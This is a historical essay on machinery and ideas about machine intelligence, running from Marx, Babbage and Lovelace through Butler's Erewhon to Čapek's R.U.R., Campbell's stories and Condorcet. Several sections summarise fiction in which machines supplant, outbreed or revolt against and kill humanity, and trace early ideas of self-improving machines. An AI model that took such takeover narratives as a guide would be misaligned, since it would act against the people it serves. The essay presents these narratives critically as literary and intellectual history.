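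Marx, too, saw that ratios like Robert Owen's include workers who never existed, such as the 100 million people England would have needed to produce its cotton yarn on spinning wheels. But he put the number of actual hand-loom weavers who lost their work to the power loom at 800,000, and some of them starved.

Employers divide a craft into repeated operations simple enough for a mechanism to perform. The skill that the worker used to bring to the tool is then in the machine, which in Marx's *Grundrisse* "is itself the virtuoso". The worker feeds the machine, watches it and corrects its mistakes. He has to follow its movements, whereas a craftsman controlled how his tool moved.

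Marx thought the machine's power came from science, natural forces and the past labour of the people who built it, though workers could easily mistake it for the machine's own. In the factory, workers experienced all of this as something outside themselves, because someone else owned the equipment and decided how to use it. Marx quoted an employers' statement that a common labourer could learn the operative's job within six months, and that "the master's machinery" mattered far more than the operative's skill.

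Marx's best evidence came from Ure, who defined the factory twice on the same page. In the first definition, workpeople of many kinds tend a system of machines "with assiduous skill". In the second, the factory is a vast automaton and the workers are among its organs. Marx noticed that these definitions are far from identical, because the first has workers acting on machines and the second reverses this. He argued that the first would fit any large-scale use of machinery, whoever owned it, while the second described machinery as capitalists used it. He could therefore accept Ure's automaton as an accurate picture of the modern factory and still deny that machinery had to produce such a factory.

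The same machines could therefore serve people under other owners. Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* that machinery would still be useful if it stopped being capital. Later in the notebooks he described a worker who steps aside from production and becomes its "watchman and regulator", while machines cut society's necessary labour to a minimum. Everyone would then have time for art and science. Walker had hoped for something similar, but Marx thought workers would first have to take control of what they produced.

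A change of owner probably would not do so much. The carriage of a spinning mule runs in and out at the same pace whoever owns it, and the people beside it have to keep up. Friedrich Engels, Marx's closest collaborator, conceded this in *On Authority*, written in 1872. He called the automatic machinery of a big factory much more despotic than small capitalists had ever been, and thought workers would have to obey its timetable under any form of society.

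Marx also trusted Ure too much about the self-acting mule. He put it first among the inventions that gave employers a weapon against strikes, and repeated Ure's prediction that it would let them discharge most of the men. Ure's book shows that employers wanted this. But the minders were still at work when Marx wrote, organised and comparatively well paid, and Marx mentioned that fine spinning still needed a workman's help. Owning a machine gave an employer much power over his workers, but less than Ure or Marx supposed.

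### John Henry

In the American ballad "John Henry", the workman beats the machine. John Henry is a black railroad worker who drives steel, hammering a long drill into rock to make holes for explosives. When the captain brings in a steam drill, John Henry swears that he will die with his hammer in his hand before he lets it beat him. In many versions he drills fourteen or fifteen feet to the steam drill's nine, and then dies.

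John Henry beats the steam drill by the measure both sides agreed on, the depth of the hole, but he dies, while the drill can start again the next morning. The captain employs John Henry and controls the drill, so the captain gets his tunnel whoever wins. Later champions who faced machines, at chess for example, mostly lost but survived.

Nobody has found a contemporary report of the race. Guy Johnson and Louis Chappell, who published the first book-length studies in 1929 and 1933, both investigated the Big Bend Tunnel in West Virginia, which the Chesapeake and Ohio Railway built between 1870 and 1872. Johnson found one old man who said he had watched the race, but others who had worked there said it never happened. John Garst, a later researcher, has argued that the race took place at a tunnel in Alabama in 1887.

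The historian Scott Reynolds Nelson, in *Steel Drivin' Man* (2006), found a John William Henry from New Jersey in the records of the Virginia penitentiary, which hired out convicts to the same railway. Nelson places him at the Lewis Tunnel, in Virginia, where convicts and steam drills worked side by side, and thinks that rock dust in his lungs killed him, as it killed many others. If he was the man in the song, John Henry was a prisoner who could not have refused the work. The identification is plausible but unproven, because the name was common and no document mentions a race.

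Railroad gangs also sang about John Henry in the slower songs that timed their hammer blows. One has the line "This old hammer killed John Henry, but it won't kill me", which Nelson takes as advice to the other men to slow down.

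## Calculating engines and the first claims about thought, 1830s and 1840s

In 1821 Charles Babbage and the astronomer John Herschel compared two sets of astronomical calculations that two people had worked out separately by hand, and they kept finding disagreements. According to *Charles Babbage and the Engines of Perfection* (Collier and MacLachlan, 1998), Babbage wished that steam could do the work. Until then steam engines had replaced horses and manual labor, and he wanted one to do mental work.

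Navigators and surveyors relied on printed tables of logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition, and the tables were full of mistakes. In *The Calculating Engine* (1834), a review of Babbage's project, Dionysius Lardner counted about 3,700 errors that the publishers of forty volumes had admitted. Babbage's own writing on the subject has at least as much to do with wages as with errors, although almost every history explains his engines by the wish to get rid of errors, as Swade notes in *Automatic Computation*.

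### Logarithms made like pins

In the 1790s the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for an enormous new set of mathematical tables. He opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at random and found the account of a pin factory, where each workman performs one small step. He recalled deciding "to manufacture my logarithms as one manufactures pins" in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*.

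Five or six mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight trained calculators used the formulas to work out starting numbers for sixty or more clerks, who only added and subtracted. Babbage reports that nine-tenths of the clerks knew no other arithmetic and usually made fewer mistakes than people who knew more. The clerks' results filled seventeen folio volumes.

Babbage saw the volumes in Paris in 1819. According to a lecture transcribed by Active Archives, he reasoned that if uneducated workers could do these sums, a machine could too. The lecturer adds that nobody on the project had used anything more complicated than a quill pen. The clerks didn't have to understand the work, so it was mechanical before anyone built a machine for it. Daston (2018), in *Calculation and the Division of Labor*, points out that observatories and nautical almanacs had divided up their calculations in this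 way long before de Prony did.

Babbage concluded that an employer should buy only as much skill as each step needs, and so should never pay a mathematician to add. In an 1822 open letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, he wrote that an engine could reduce a staff of ninety-six calculators to twelve, replacing the clerks but keeping the mathematicians.

### The method of differences

A clerk who can only add can still produce a table of squares, because the gaps between the squares follow a simple pattern.

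| Number | Square | Gap to the next square | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 9 | 2 |
| 5 | 25 | 11 | 2 |

The last column never changes. To get the row for 4 from the row for 3, the clerk adds 7 to 9 to get the new square, 16, and adds 2 to 7 to get the new gap, 9. Anyone who starts with 1, 3 and 2 can continue the table forever without multiplying. Cubes need one more column, and each higher power needs another.

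The differences between successive logarithms never become constant, even when taken repeatedly. But a polynomial approximates logarithms closely enough over a short range, so de Prony's trained calculators gave the clerks new starting numbers for each range.

Babbage's Difference Engine did the clerks' part with columns of numbered wheels. He had a small model working in 1822 and tried it on the formula x² + x + 41, which gives a series beginning 41, 43, 47, 53. A friend wrote down the numbers as they appeared. The friend kept ahead at first, but once the numbers reached four figures the model was at least as fast. In another trial it produced thirty numbers in two and a half minutes. Babbage was comparing the machine with a man who only copied the results and would have been far slower if he had also done the sums.

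Mathematicians like this formula because its first forty values are all prime numbers. The next value, 1,681, is 41 times 41. The model calculated it by two additions, as it had the primes, and a person had to notice that the run of primes had ended.

Babbage began the full-sized machine in 1823 with government money, had part of it assembled by 1833, and abandoned it in 1842, according to the dates in his *Passages from the Life of a Philosopher*. He never finished any of his engines.

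### Thinking, or only adding

Lady Byron, the poet's widow, saw the finished portion in 1833 and called it "the thinking machine". Babbage's friend Harry Buxton later wrote that Babbage had "taught wheelwork to think", but qualified this with "or at least to do the office of thought".

Babbage used this kind of language too. Adding 1 to 9,999 changes every digit, because each wheel that passes nine has to push the next one forward. In his earlier designs these carries happened one after another, which was slow for large numbers. He then devised a mechanism that used the wheels already standing at nine to make all the carries at once. In *Passages*, he described this as teaching the mechanism "to foresee", which somewhat overstates what his ingenious arrangement of levers did.

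Adding machines surpass people in one narrow respect. A person who adds 526,314 and 131,524 has to deal with the columns one at a time, whereas a machine can turn all six wheels together. Whipple and Ludgate (1914), in *Calculating Machines*, correctly called this task "beyond the human brain".

Historians have asked whether calculating engines raised the status of machinery or lowered that of calculation. Simon Schaffer stressed the rise in machinery's status in "Babbage's Intelligence" (1994), arguing that an engine looked intelligent partly because the people whose labour it depended on were out of sight. Visitors to Babbage's drawing room saw brass wheels producing answers, but not the toolmakers and draughtsmen who had spent years on them. Babbage took the credit for the intelligence, much as a mill owner did in Andrew Ure's account of the factory.

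Daston (1994), in *Enlightenment calculations*, describes how eighteenth-century writers treated calculation as a mark of a fine mind, and how it lost that prestige after de Prony showed that people with almost no education could do it. The history site MacTutor also credits de Prony's project with much of the change. According to the site, governments later hired women, who had mostly been excluded from mathematics, to calculate tables until the end of the Second World War.

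Both things happened, but Daston's explanation accounts for more. Most educated people concluded that adding had never needed much mind, as Douglas Hofstadter would later conclude about chess. If adding had kept its old prestige, a machine that added well might have seemed a rival to the mind. Daston also warns against treating Babbage's engines as the start of artificial intelligence. She argues that turning calculation into a series of fixed steps was a long way from doing the same to intelligence, which first required people to find it both possible and desirable to think of intelligence as calculation.

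### Poe and the chess player

Edgar Allan Poe assumed that arithmetic was a low form of mental work. In April 1836 the Southern Literary Messenger printed his essay on the Turk, a life-sized figure that sat at a cabinet and played chess, usually very well. Poe tried to prove that a man was hidden inside it. Wolfgang von Kempelen had built the Turk in Vienna in about 1770, and the showman Johann Maelzel was then touring America with it.

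Poe saw no analogy between Babbage's calculating engine and the Turk, Maelzel's chess player. He argued that wheels can carry out a sum because each step follows necessarily from the one before, but that somebody must choose the moves in chess because no move has to follow from the last. If the Turk were a pure machine, he wrote, it would be "beyond comparison, the most wonderful invention of mankind" (quoted in Ellison, 2017, *Poe Exposes Maelzel's Automated Chess Player, Part II*).

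Poe also noticed that the Turk sometimes lost. He reasoned that a pure machine would always win, because an inventor who had discovered how to make a machine play chess could extend the same principle until it won every game.

This inference fails, partly because perfect play may not be enough to win. In chess, either one side can force a win from the start or both can force at least a draw, and nobody has proved which. If both can force a draw, even a perfect machine would not beat an opponent who also made no mistakes.

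Extending the principle is also much harder than Poe supposed. A machine needs only the rules to make a legal move, but to be sure of winning it would have to work through the possible replies, and the replies to those, to the end of the game. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon estimated the number of possible games at about 10 to the power of 120. Deep Blue, which had no hidden human player, lost a game even in the match it won in 1997.

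Poe's reasoning holds when the problem is small enough. In about 1912 the Spanish engineer Leonardo Torres Quevedo built a machine that played only one chess ending, king and rook against king, and always won.

Poe was still right that a man was hidden inside the Turk, and he had better evidence than the games it lost. Maelzel's assistant, William Schlumberger, had no obvious duties and was never in sight during play. In June 1836, the New-York Spectator's *Notice of Maelzel's Chess-Player* highlighted this point and noted that Schlumberger's illness in Richmond had interrupted the exhibition. Poe wrongly thought the hidden man watched the board through gauze in the figure's chest, but the man sat in the cabinet and followed the game from magnets under the squares.

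Babbage disagreed with Poe's premise. In *Passages* he wrote that "every game of skill is susceptible of being played by an automaton", and he sketched a procedure that would check whether the game was already won or lost, then look for a move that won at once, then for one that led to a win later. He thought of raising money for his engines by exhibiting a machine that played noughts and crosses, but gave up the idea.

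### The Analytical Engine

Babbage had planned the Difference Engine for formulas up to the sixth power, but it could only repeat a single routine of additions. From 1834 he worked on a much more ambitious design, the Analytical Engine. *The Little Engines that Could've* (Collier, 1970) dates the engine's main development to the years up to 1847.

The new design held numbers in one part and operated on them in another. In *On the mathematical powers of the calculating engine*, Babbage called these parts the "store" and the "mill". Punched cards controlled both. Babbage borrowed them from the Jacquard loom, in which holes in a card determine which threads rise. One set of cards selected the operation (addition, subtraction, multiplication or division), and another selected the numbers. The engine could repeat a group of cards many times. It could also skip cards depending on an earlier result,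 such as whether a subtraction had gone below zero.

Babbage expected the Analytical Engine to multiply two twenty-figure numbers in three minutes. Its new design mattered more than its speed, because changing the cards would let the same machine carry out any calculation that somebody knew how to break into steps.

Babbage described his Analytical Engine, which nobody ever built, in Turin in 1840. Luigi Menabrea, a military engineer, published an account of it in French two years later. Ada Lovelace, Lady Byron's daughter, translated the article and added notes that were much longer than the original. *Sketch of the Analytical Engine invented by Charles Babbage, Esq* (1843) became the main description of the machine.

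Writers have long argued over how much of the Notes was Lovelace's. Babbage recalled that he suggested several of the examples and she chose among them. He offered to do the algebra for the hardest one, a procedure for calculating the Bernoulli numbers, and she sent it back because he had made "a grave mistake". *Lovelace and Babbage and the Creation of the 1843 Notes* criticizes most books for turning one of the two into a minor figure in the other's story.

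### Lovelace on what the engine could do

Menabrea had divided mathematics into a mechanical part, which follows fixed laws, and a part that needs reasoning. He assigned the engine only the mechanical part and said the engine was not a thinking being and could not proceed by trial and guesswork. Lovelace added in a footnote that readers should not take this too strictly, since the engine could find out which of several cases had arisen and change its course accordingly.

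Ada Lovelace's boldest suggestion was that the Analytical Engine might act on "other things besides number", provided people could express the relations between those things in the same abstract terms as mathematical operations. If someone could express the relations between musical notes in this way, for example, the engine "might compose elaborate and scientific pieces of music". She did not say that anyone had managed this or soon would.

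In her last note, Lovelace warned against exaggerating the engine's powers. She wrote that it had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". She thought it could follow a piece of mathematics but not discover one.

These two claims are consistent if originating something means supplying its rules, even though a new piece of music would seem to be original. An engine could produce a tune that nobody had heard before, but the people who worked out the rules of harmony and punched the cards would still have determined what it was. Lovelace did not consider the harder question of whether a machine could ever acquire rules that its makers had not given it, which Alan Turing took up a century later.

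Lovelace thought the engine would help mathematics advance indirectly. Mathematicians would have to rearrange their formulas to prepare a problem for the cards, and she expected them to understand the formulas better as a result.

She also predicted how the public would react to the machine, which existed only in drawings and a few trial parts, and her prediction has held up very well. She wrote that people tend to overrate a remarkable new thing and then undervalue it when they find that they expected too much.

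### "A Thinking Machine!"

Four years later a small religious paper in Michigan overrated a much simpler machine in the way she had warned against, though perhaps as a joke. The *Primitive Expounder* reprinted an item from the *Common School Advocate* under the words "A Thinking Machine!" The *Advocate*'s editor had met a man on the way to Cincinnati who was showing a calculator worked by a crank. It added, subtracted, multiplied and divided, and the man promised it was equally good at higher mathematics.

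The editor feared that such machines would do great harm in schools, because pupils would no longer have to think. The *Expounder* then asked, in a sentence that seems to be its own, whether such machines, once perfected, might work out how to correct their own faults and go on to produce "ideas beyond the ken of mortal mind!"

An archived version of Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* credits the passage to R. Thornton, the editor of the *Expounder*, and places it in volume 4, page 281, published at Ann Arbor in 1847. Thornton is the most likely author of the last sentence, though papers like the *Expounder* often printed other people's remarks. Wikipedia's shortened quotation leaves out the words "The Editor thinks", so it wrongly attributes the other man's worry about schools to Thornton. The article also calls the calculator a recent invention, although Charles Thomas had patented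 a machine for the same four operations in France in 1820.

In the sentence, machines improve themselves and end up with thoughts that people cannot follow, an idea missing from Lovelace's Notes. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas about the dangers of intelligent machines, finds the first hint of an intelligence explosion in John von Neumann's work of 1948, a century later. But the *Expounder*'s writer gave no reason to expect any of this. A crank-driven calculator could not examine its own design, let alone change it, and the writer did not suggest how a better one might do so. The writer had probably never seen the calculator, whereas Lovelace understood the machine she described well enough to say what it could not do.

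## Machines as successors, 1863 to 1930s

The *Primitive Expounder* imagined machines that improved themselves, but did not suggest how. Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) described a process by which complicated living things could develop without a designer. By 1863 Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, had applied this process to machinery.

The idea of machines reproducing was older than Darwin's book. In Benjamin Disraeli's novel *Coningsby* (1844), the narrator calls the sight of "machines making machines" in industrial Manchester "the mystery of mysteries". J. A. Etzler had already relied on such machines for his paradise without work. Taylor (2023) points out in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* that Etzler's machines were to make more of themselves from moulds, and that his accounts assumed their number would grow tenfold every year.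 At that rate, one machine would become a billion in nine years, but the copies would be no better than the original.

In 1860 the American botanist Asa Gray, explaining Darwin to readers of *The Atlantic*, compared species with boats. If boats could breed, he wrote, people would keep the best for each purpose, and the kinds in between would die out. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020), calls this perhaps the first published comparison between evolution and technology. Butler instead used the evolution of animals to predict what machines would become.

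### The letter from Cellarius

Butler's "Darwin among the Machines" appeared in *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, on 13 June 1863, signed "Cellarius". The letter, which Butler's *Canterbury Pieces* reprints, makes an argument in five steps:

1. Machines vary and descend from earlier machines. The watch, for example, developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century.
2. People decide which kinds survive. Usefulness to man does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants.
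3. Machines change much faster than living things. They have already gone from the lever to the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest ship of the day.
4. People keep giving machines more "self-regulating, self-acting power", and this will serve machines as intellect has served people.
5. In the course of ages machines will therefore surpass us, and man will be to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man".

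The fourth step is the weakest, because a machine can regulate itself more and more finely without acquiring any aims. Richard Roberts's self-acting mule varied the speed of its own spindles, but it could not decide whether to spin. Butler also expected machines to exceed people in power and in self-control, with no greed, jealousy or guilty conscience. This standard of comparison is peculiar, because even the simplest machines already meet the second part of it.

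Butler thought the machines would treat us kindly. He reasoned that people look after their horses and sheep because they need them, and that machines would need people to feed them, mend them and deliver their young. He was plainly being playful, since he also wrote that meat-eating had made the lower animals happier on the whole.

This kindness depends on the machines needing people, and Butler wavered about how long they would. He first wrote that the birth of new machines would "remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he allowed that machines might develop reproductive organs, because people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". Machines that could reproduce without help would have much less reason to be kind, though Butler did not say so.

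Butler called for "war to the death" against every machine of every sort. If this was impossible, he argued, that proved our servitude had already begun. But he confused needing a thing with obeying it. People don't obey wheat, though they cannot give it up either.

### Machines as limbs

In 1865, back in London, Butler sent The Press a reply to his own earlier article. He called it "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "drunken night thoughts", and blamed it on a glass of hot whisky. He wrote that it was a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph over mankind. He argued that machines were extra limbs, which people, unlike animals, could plan and add to their own bodies. In his account, an umbrella was an organ, a pocket-book held part of a man's memory, and a railway train was a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once".

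On this view a machine is part of whoever uses it, so it cannot surpass people in general and can only help some people surpass others. Butler applied the engine-builders' unit to people, writing that a rich man could be "reckoned by his horse-power", meaning the number of foot-pounds he could afford to set in motion. He called the Rothschilds, the banking family, the most astonishing organisms the world had seen. He admitted that these remarks were open to question, but they imply that control of machines depends on who owns them, a point Marx would soon make more seriously.

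Butler also ranked peoples by their tools, as Babbage had. He thought Chinese civilisation had become as fixed as that of the ants because the Chinese had stopped inventing new tools, which he regarded as limbs.

### The Book of the Machines

Butler put both views into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), whose narrator finds a country that has destroyed its machines. A professor there had written a book arguing that machines would replace the human race, and the narrator translates long extracts from it.

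In the professor's book, people improve machines because it pays, and the machines themselves never rebel or want anything. A manufacturer who keeps his old machines while his rivals buy better ones will lose his business, so everyone works to improve machinery and comes to depend on it more. The professor thinks that people stripped of all their tools and clothing would be extinct in six weeks. He complains that machines have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests".

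He also answers the objection that machines cannot breed. Some flowers cannot reproduce without a bee, yet nobody denies that they reproduce. Machines already helped to make nearly every machine in use, and people could help them reproduce as bees help flowers. In 1863 Butler had treated reproduction without human help as a distant prospect that would change everything, but in *Erewhon* the machines multiply well enough with people working for them.

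A second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are limbs, much as Butler had argued in 1865. This writer's one serious fear is that machines will "so equalise men's powers" that competition slackens, weak people pass on their weakness, and the human body withers. *Babbage Meets Darwin* presents this as Butler's own warning about machines, but in the novel it comes from the writer who defends them.

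In Butler's *Erewhon*, the professor won the argument, and the country destroyed all machinery that had been in use for 271 years or less. It settled on that figure through a series of compromises. One dispute was over a mangle that washerwomen were fond of. The law also forbade further invention and treated inventors as if they had typhus, which is a grave crime there because the country punishes illness.

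This ban is narrower than the one Cellarius wanted, which would have spared no machine. The professor feared existing machines less than the speed at which they were changing, so the Erewhonians could keep their old tools as long as nobody improved them. The ban is still in force when the narrator arrives with a watch in his pocket, but offences have become so rare that the authorities are lenient, and they want the watch for their museum.

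### How far Butler was joking

Some reviewers thought the machine chapters ridiculed Darwin. Samuel Butler denied this in a letter to Darwin of 11 May 1872. He called the theory that machines would supplant people "obviously absurd" and said he had first developed it "for mere fun", "without a particle of serious meaning". In the novel he had wanted to show how easily an ingenious writer can make nonsense plausible. His target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that argues from the natural world. Samuel Butler had kept quiet about this target partly because his novel already contained as much heresy as he dared to print.

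In the *Preface to Second Edition*, Butler repeats the denial publicly. He calls the chapters an example of "the specious misuse of analogy" and hints at a target without naming it. In a second letter to Darwin, Butler promised that the new edition would show he had not intended any "villainy by the machines".

Butler admired Darwin and had good reason to soothe him, so his letters alone would be weak evidence. But his earlier conduct supports them. He had defended the *Origin* in the Christchurch newspaper before he wrote as Cellarius, and in 1865 he publicly called the takeover theory a mistake. *Babbage Meets Darwin* assumes that the professor's arguments represent Butler's own thinking, which is hard to reconcile with the letters or his earlier conduct.

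Butler took the idea of machines as limbs more seriously. In the *Preface to the Revised Edition* he recalled that it had led him to the theory of his later book *Life and Habit*, which he still believed to be "quite sound". So he is a poor example of a Victorian who expected machines to take over. But his joke contained a good argument, which later readers, including Alan Turing, took up.

### Selection by buyers and engineers

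Natural selection works on offspring that differ slightly from their parents. The differences arise regardless of whether they would be useful, and those that help an animal survive and breed become more common without anyone having to choose them.

Engineers do choose, as Roberts did when he redesigned his spinning mule instead of waiting for a lucky accident to improve it. They can also borrow from unrelated machines, as Babbage borrowed punched cards from a loom, while a horse cannot borrow gills from a fish. Foresight and borrowing help explain why machines change so much faster than animals. Because this change depends on engineers, it will slow down if they run out of ideas or nobody pays them.

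Breeding is a closer comparison than natural selection, and Darwin himself began the *Origin* with breeders. But it leads to a different conclusion from Butler's. Dog owners have bred dogs that suit them, and machines that people select for usefulness should likewise become more useful. Nothing in that process favours a machine that rules its buyer, so Butler's second step counts against his fifth.

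In 1910 an editorial in *Century Path*, an American Theosophist newsletter, objected to all such comparisons, arguing that technology develops only through conscious human selection. Cellarius had already granted that people do the selecting. The professor in *Erewhon* has a better answer, because his manufacturers all choose consciously and still get a result that none of them chose. Each might prefer that nobody had the new machine, but each has to buy it once a rival does. Buyers' choices also affect people who have no say in them. Mill owners ordered the self-acting mule to get rid of their striking spinners.

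The professor's argument is therefore about competition, and it would hold even if Darwin had been wrong about animals.

### Marshall's learning machine

The comparison with natural selection holds only if machines can copy themselves, with accidental differences, and find their own fuel. Alfred Marshall, later one of the most influential economists of his time, described such machines to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867. In his paper, "Ye Machine", he examined how much of the mind a mechanism could account for.

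Marshall imagined a machine that contained many wheels and could sense its surroundings and act on them. Whenever two wheels turned together, the machine joined them with a loose band, which tightened with each repetition. For example, one wheel might turn when the machine sees a flame and another when it feels heat. At first the band between them slips, but after enough burns, the sight of a flame turns the heat wheel too, and the machine has learned to expect heat. It could also learn from the good or bad results of its actions. Marshall then added a second level of machinery, the "Cerebrum", which would let the machine work through a sequence of events before they happened.

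Ada Lovelace had said that the Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Marshall's machine would form habits that nobody had ordered, although its maker would still have designed how it formed them.

Marshall then suggested that the machine might make others like itself, with small accidental differences. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and last longest, and natural selection "would thus be in full operation". He thought such machines might evolve sympathy and a moral character. Unlike Butler's machines, they would compete for their own survival rather than for buyers. But Marshall was proposing a theory of learning and made no forecast about the human race. The paper remained out of print until 1994, so it can have had little influence on the novelists.

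### What becomes of people

Taylor and Dorin sort the futures in these works under three headings: machines take over as the dominant intelligent species, machines change the course of human evolution, or machines change how people live together. One work can fall under all three. Because the headings describe outcomes, stories in which machines take over for different reasons are grouped together.

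George Eliot's last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), covers all three in a few pages. Its narrator has watched a machine at the Bank of England that weighs gold coins and throws out the light ones, and he imagines that its descendants will be able to supply, repair and reproduce themselves. They will put labourers out of work first and the most highly skilled people last. The human body will grow "pale, pulpy, and cretinous", and then humanity will die out. His friend Trost replies, as Cellarius had, that machines depend on us. The narrator doubts that they always will, because the better machines become, the less tending they need.

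Eliot added the idea that the successors might feel nothing. They would carry on "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with nobody "even to enjoy the silence". Her narrator suggests that machines would work better without consciousness, which he describes as a noisy accompaniment to human labour. Eliot thus distinguished doing everything people do from having a mind like theirs, a distinction that writers on superior machines often miss. Butler thought she had copied *Erewhon*, but she may well have reached the idea without him, since she knew Darwin and had read the *Origin* within days of its publication.

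E. M. Forster, who acknowledged Butler's influence, wrote about human dependence on machines in his story "The Machine Stops" (1909). People live underground in separate rooms, exchange ideas at a distance, and receive food, medicine and music through tubes from a worldwide Machine. They are physically feeble, partly because their society kills any baby who promises to be too strong. A "mending apparatus" repairs the Machine's faults. Unlike the machines Butler's Cellarius feared, this one still needs people, because the mending apparatus can itself break down. When it does, nobody understands the whole Machine well enough to mend it, and civilisation collapses.

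In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), the crystallographer J. D. Bernal expected people to replace more and more of the body with artificial parts. *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*, another chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, quotes his view that "Normal man is an evolutionary dead end". His mechanical man is a person who has chosen to change, so machines do not take over from humans. Bernal thought people would keep any artificial life they created under control and let it evolve freely only in experiments.

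Bernal also designed space colonies that multiply. Each is a hollow globe about ten miles across, whose twenty or thirty thousand inhabitants would build a new globe alongside the old one. The globes would differ according to their construction and their colonists, and they would compete for sunlight and asteroid material until some colony had to leave the solar system. Selection would act on whole societies together with their machinery, so there is little point in asking which of the two is evolving. Bernal thought dislike of mechanisation was a major obstacle, and he accepted that humanity might split into two species, one mechanical and one living closer to nature.

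### Robots that rebel and machines that design machines

The Hungarian satirist Frigyes Karinthy sent Gulliver to a planet of musical machines in *Voyage to Faremido* (1916). Six or seven of the machines build each new one in a factory, and Gulliver admits that this method is more reliable than human reproduction because the builders can inspect every part. Earlier writers had seldom compared machines with people on how well they make their own kind.

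Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which gave English the word "robot", added open revolt to the idea of machines as successors. In the play, a company makes robots from artificial living matter, not metal, and sells them as cheap workers. Robots do most of the work of making new robots, but people keep the formula for the living matter in a safe. Then one of the company's scientists gives some robots human-like feelings. They come to despise their masters and kill almost all humans.

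The formula is the last thing the people can bargain with, because without it the robots will wear out and leave no successors. According to Taylor and Dorin, Čapek is the only one of these writers who engages significantly with human control over the machines' reproduction. In the play, that control fails because people have burned the formula. Nitschke and Eiben, in *From R.U.R. to Robot Evolution*, quote the advice that Alquist, the last man alive, gives near the end: "If you want to live, then mate like animals!"

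Čapek's robots need a motive to revolt, and a scientist has to supply it by giving them feelings. In the professor's account in *Erewhon*, the machines can supplant people without any motive. This makes his version harder to stage and harder to dismiss. An owner might prevent a robot revolt by leaving out the feelings or keeping the formula safe, but neither precaution would help against competitors who all want better machines.

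In "Automata" (1929), a story by the British writer S. Fowler Wright, machines learn to reproduce and then to design their own offspring, and people die out. Wright presents this as the next stage of evolution. Only a war that destroyed the world's machinery and the conditions for making more could have prevented it. Butler had proposed the same remedy, but Wright's characters never try it.

Machines also design better machines in John W. Campbell's "The Last Evolution" (1932), but the mood is friendlier. The machines live peacefully with people until invaders arrive from another solar system. To fight them, the machines design a more intelligent machine, which designs a better one, and so on until one defeats the invaders. Humans die out before then, and one of the last two consoles the other with the thought that the machines will carry on evolution in a body that "overnight leaps ahead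 to new heights". In Campbell's later story about the machine that looks after people too well, its makers had given it the task of building better versions of itself.

Designing a successor is different from both natural selection and breeding. *The Next Evolution*, a later chapter of Taylor and Dorin's book, points out that a machine might copy everything it had learned straight into its offspring, or design them to be better, without having to wait for accidents or customers. Campbell's story describes this chain of improving machines more than thirty years before I. J. Good argued that it could really happen.

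Campbell did not explain how a machine would know that its new design was better, but the invaders provide a test, since any design that fails to stop them needs more work. He also assumed that each machine would be able to design the next one. In Joseph E. Kelleam's "Rust" (1939), robots have outlived the human race and try to build more of their own kind, but they corrode before they can work out how.

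## Laws of accelerating progress, 1794 to 1960

John W. Campbell chose how quickly his fictional machines improved to suit his plots. Other writers wanted a rule for the speed of progress and, if possible, a date for what would come next. Most of them were thinking about humanity's powers as a whole, including machines. Robert Owen wrote of an accelerating ratio in 1820, but he gave no rule for it, and he was not the first to think that progress speeds up.

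### Condorcet and the jury

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and revolutionary, spent his last months hiding from an arrest warrant and writing a history of the human mind. The book has nine chapters on the past and one on the future. Condorcet argued that science improves education, and that better education improves science in turn. He pointed out that someone leaving school in the 1790s could know more mathematics than Isaac Newton had, and that later students could overtake earlier geniuses in the same way. He expected the average human lifespan to keep increasing forever. He meant to supply proofs in a larger work, but he died in prison in 1794.

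In *Nicolas de Condorcet and the First Intelligence Explosion Hypothesis*, Prasad (2019) argues that Condorcet was the first to model an intelligence explosion mathematically. The model is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem assumes that people judge independently whether a statement is true, and that each has the same better-than-even chance of being right. As the group grows, the chance that the majority is right approaches certainty. If each person is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of three is right about 65% of the time, in a group of 11 about 75%, and in a group of 101 about 98%.

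The gains in accuracy shrink as the group grows, which is nearly the opposite of an explosion. The first hundred people raise the group's accuracy by 38 percentage points, and the next million can add only two more. Prasad calls the limit "Condorcet's singularity", but the curve flattens out instead of shooting upwards as it would at a singularity. The theorem also doesn't involve time, so it cannot show anything speeding up.

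Prasad's better argument is about feedback. Groups that judge more accurately will teach better, which makes each member more accurate, and will improve medicine, which makes the group larger. In a second paper, *Back to the Future*, he treats an intelligence explosion as requiring many beliefs to become much more likely to be true in a short time. A society could keep finding new questions after settling the old ones, so its knowledge could keep growing even if the accuracy of each answer has a limit.

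That reply is fair, but the feedback comes from the verbal account in Condorcet's history, and the theorem doesn't establish it. Condorcet deserves credit for an early theory of accelerating progress, though in his theory people become more intelligent by teaching one another, and machines do no thinking.

Thomas Malthus wrote his *Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) partly against Condorcet, arguing that population always presses on the supply of food. People were still having that argument in 1960, when three engineers proposed a law of accelerating population growth.

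### Praying to the dynamo

The American historian Henry Adams spent much of 1900 at the Great Exposition in Paris. His guide, the astronomer Samuel Langley, showed him the hall of dynamos, the machines that turn motion into electricity. Adams recalls in *The Dynamo and the Virgin*, a chapter of his autobiography, that the great wheel spun within arm's length and barely hummed, and that "before the end, one began to pray to it". He came to sense a moral power in these forty-foot machines, "much as the early Christians felt the Cross".

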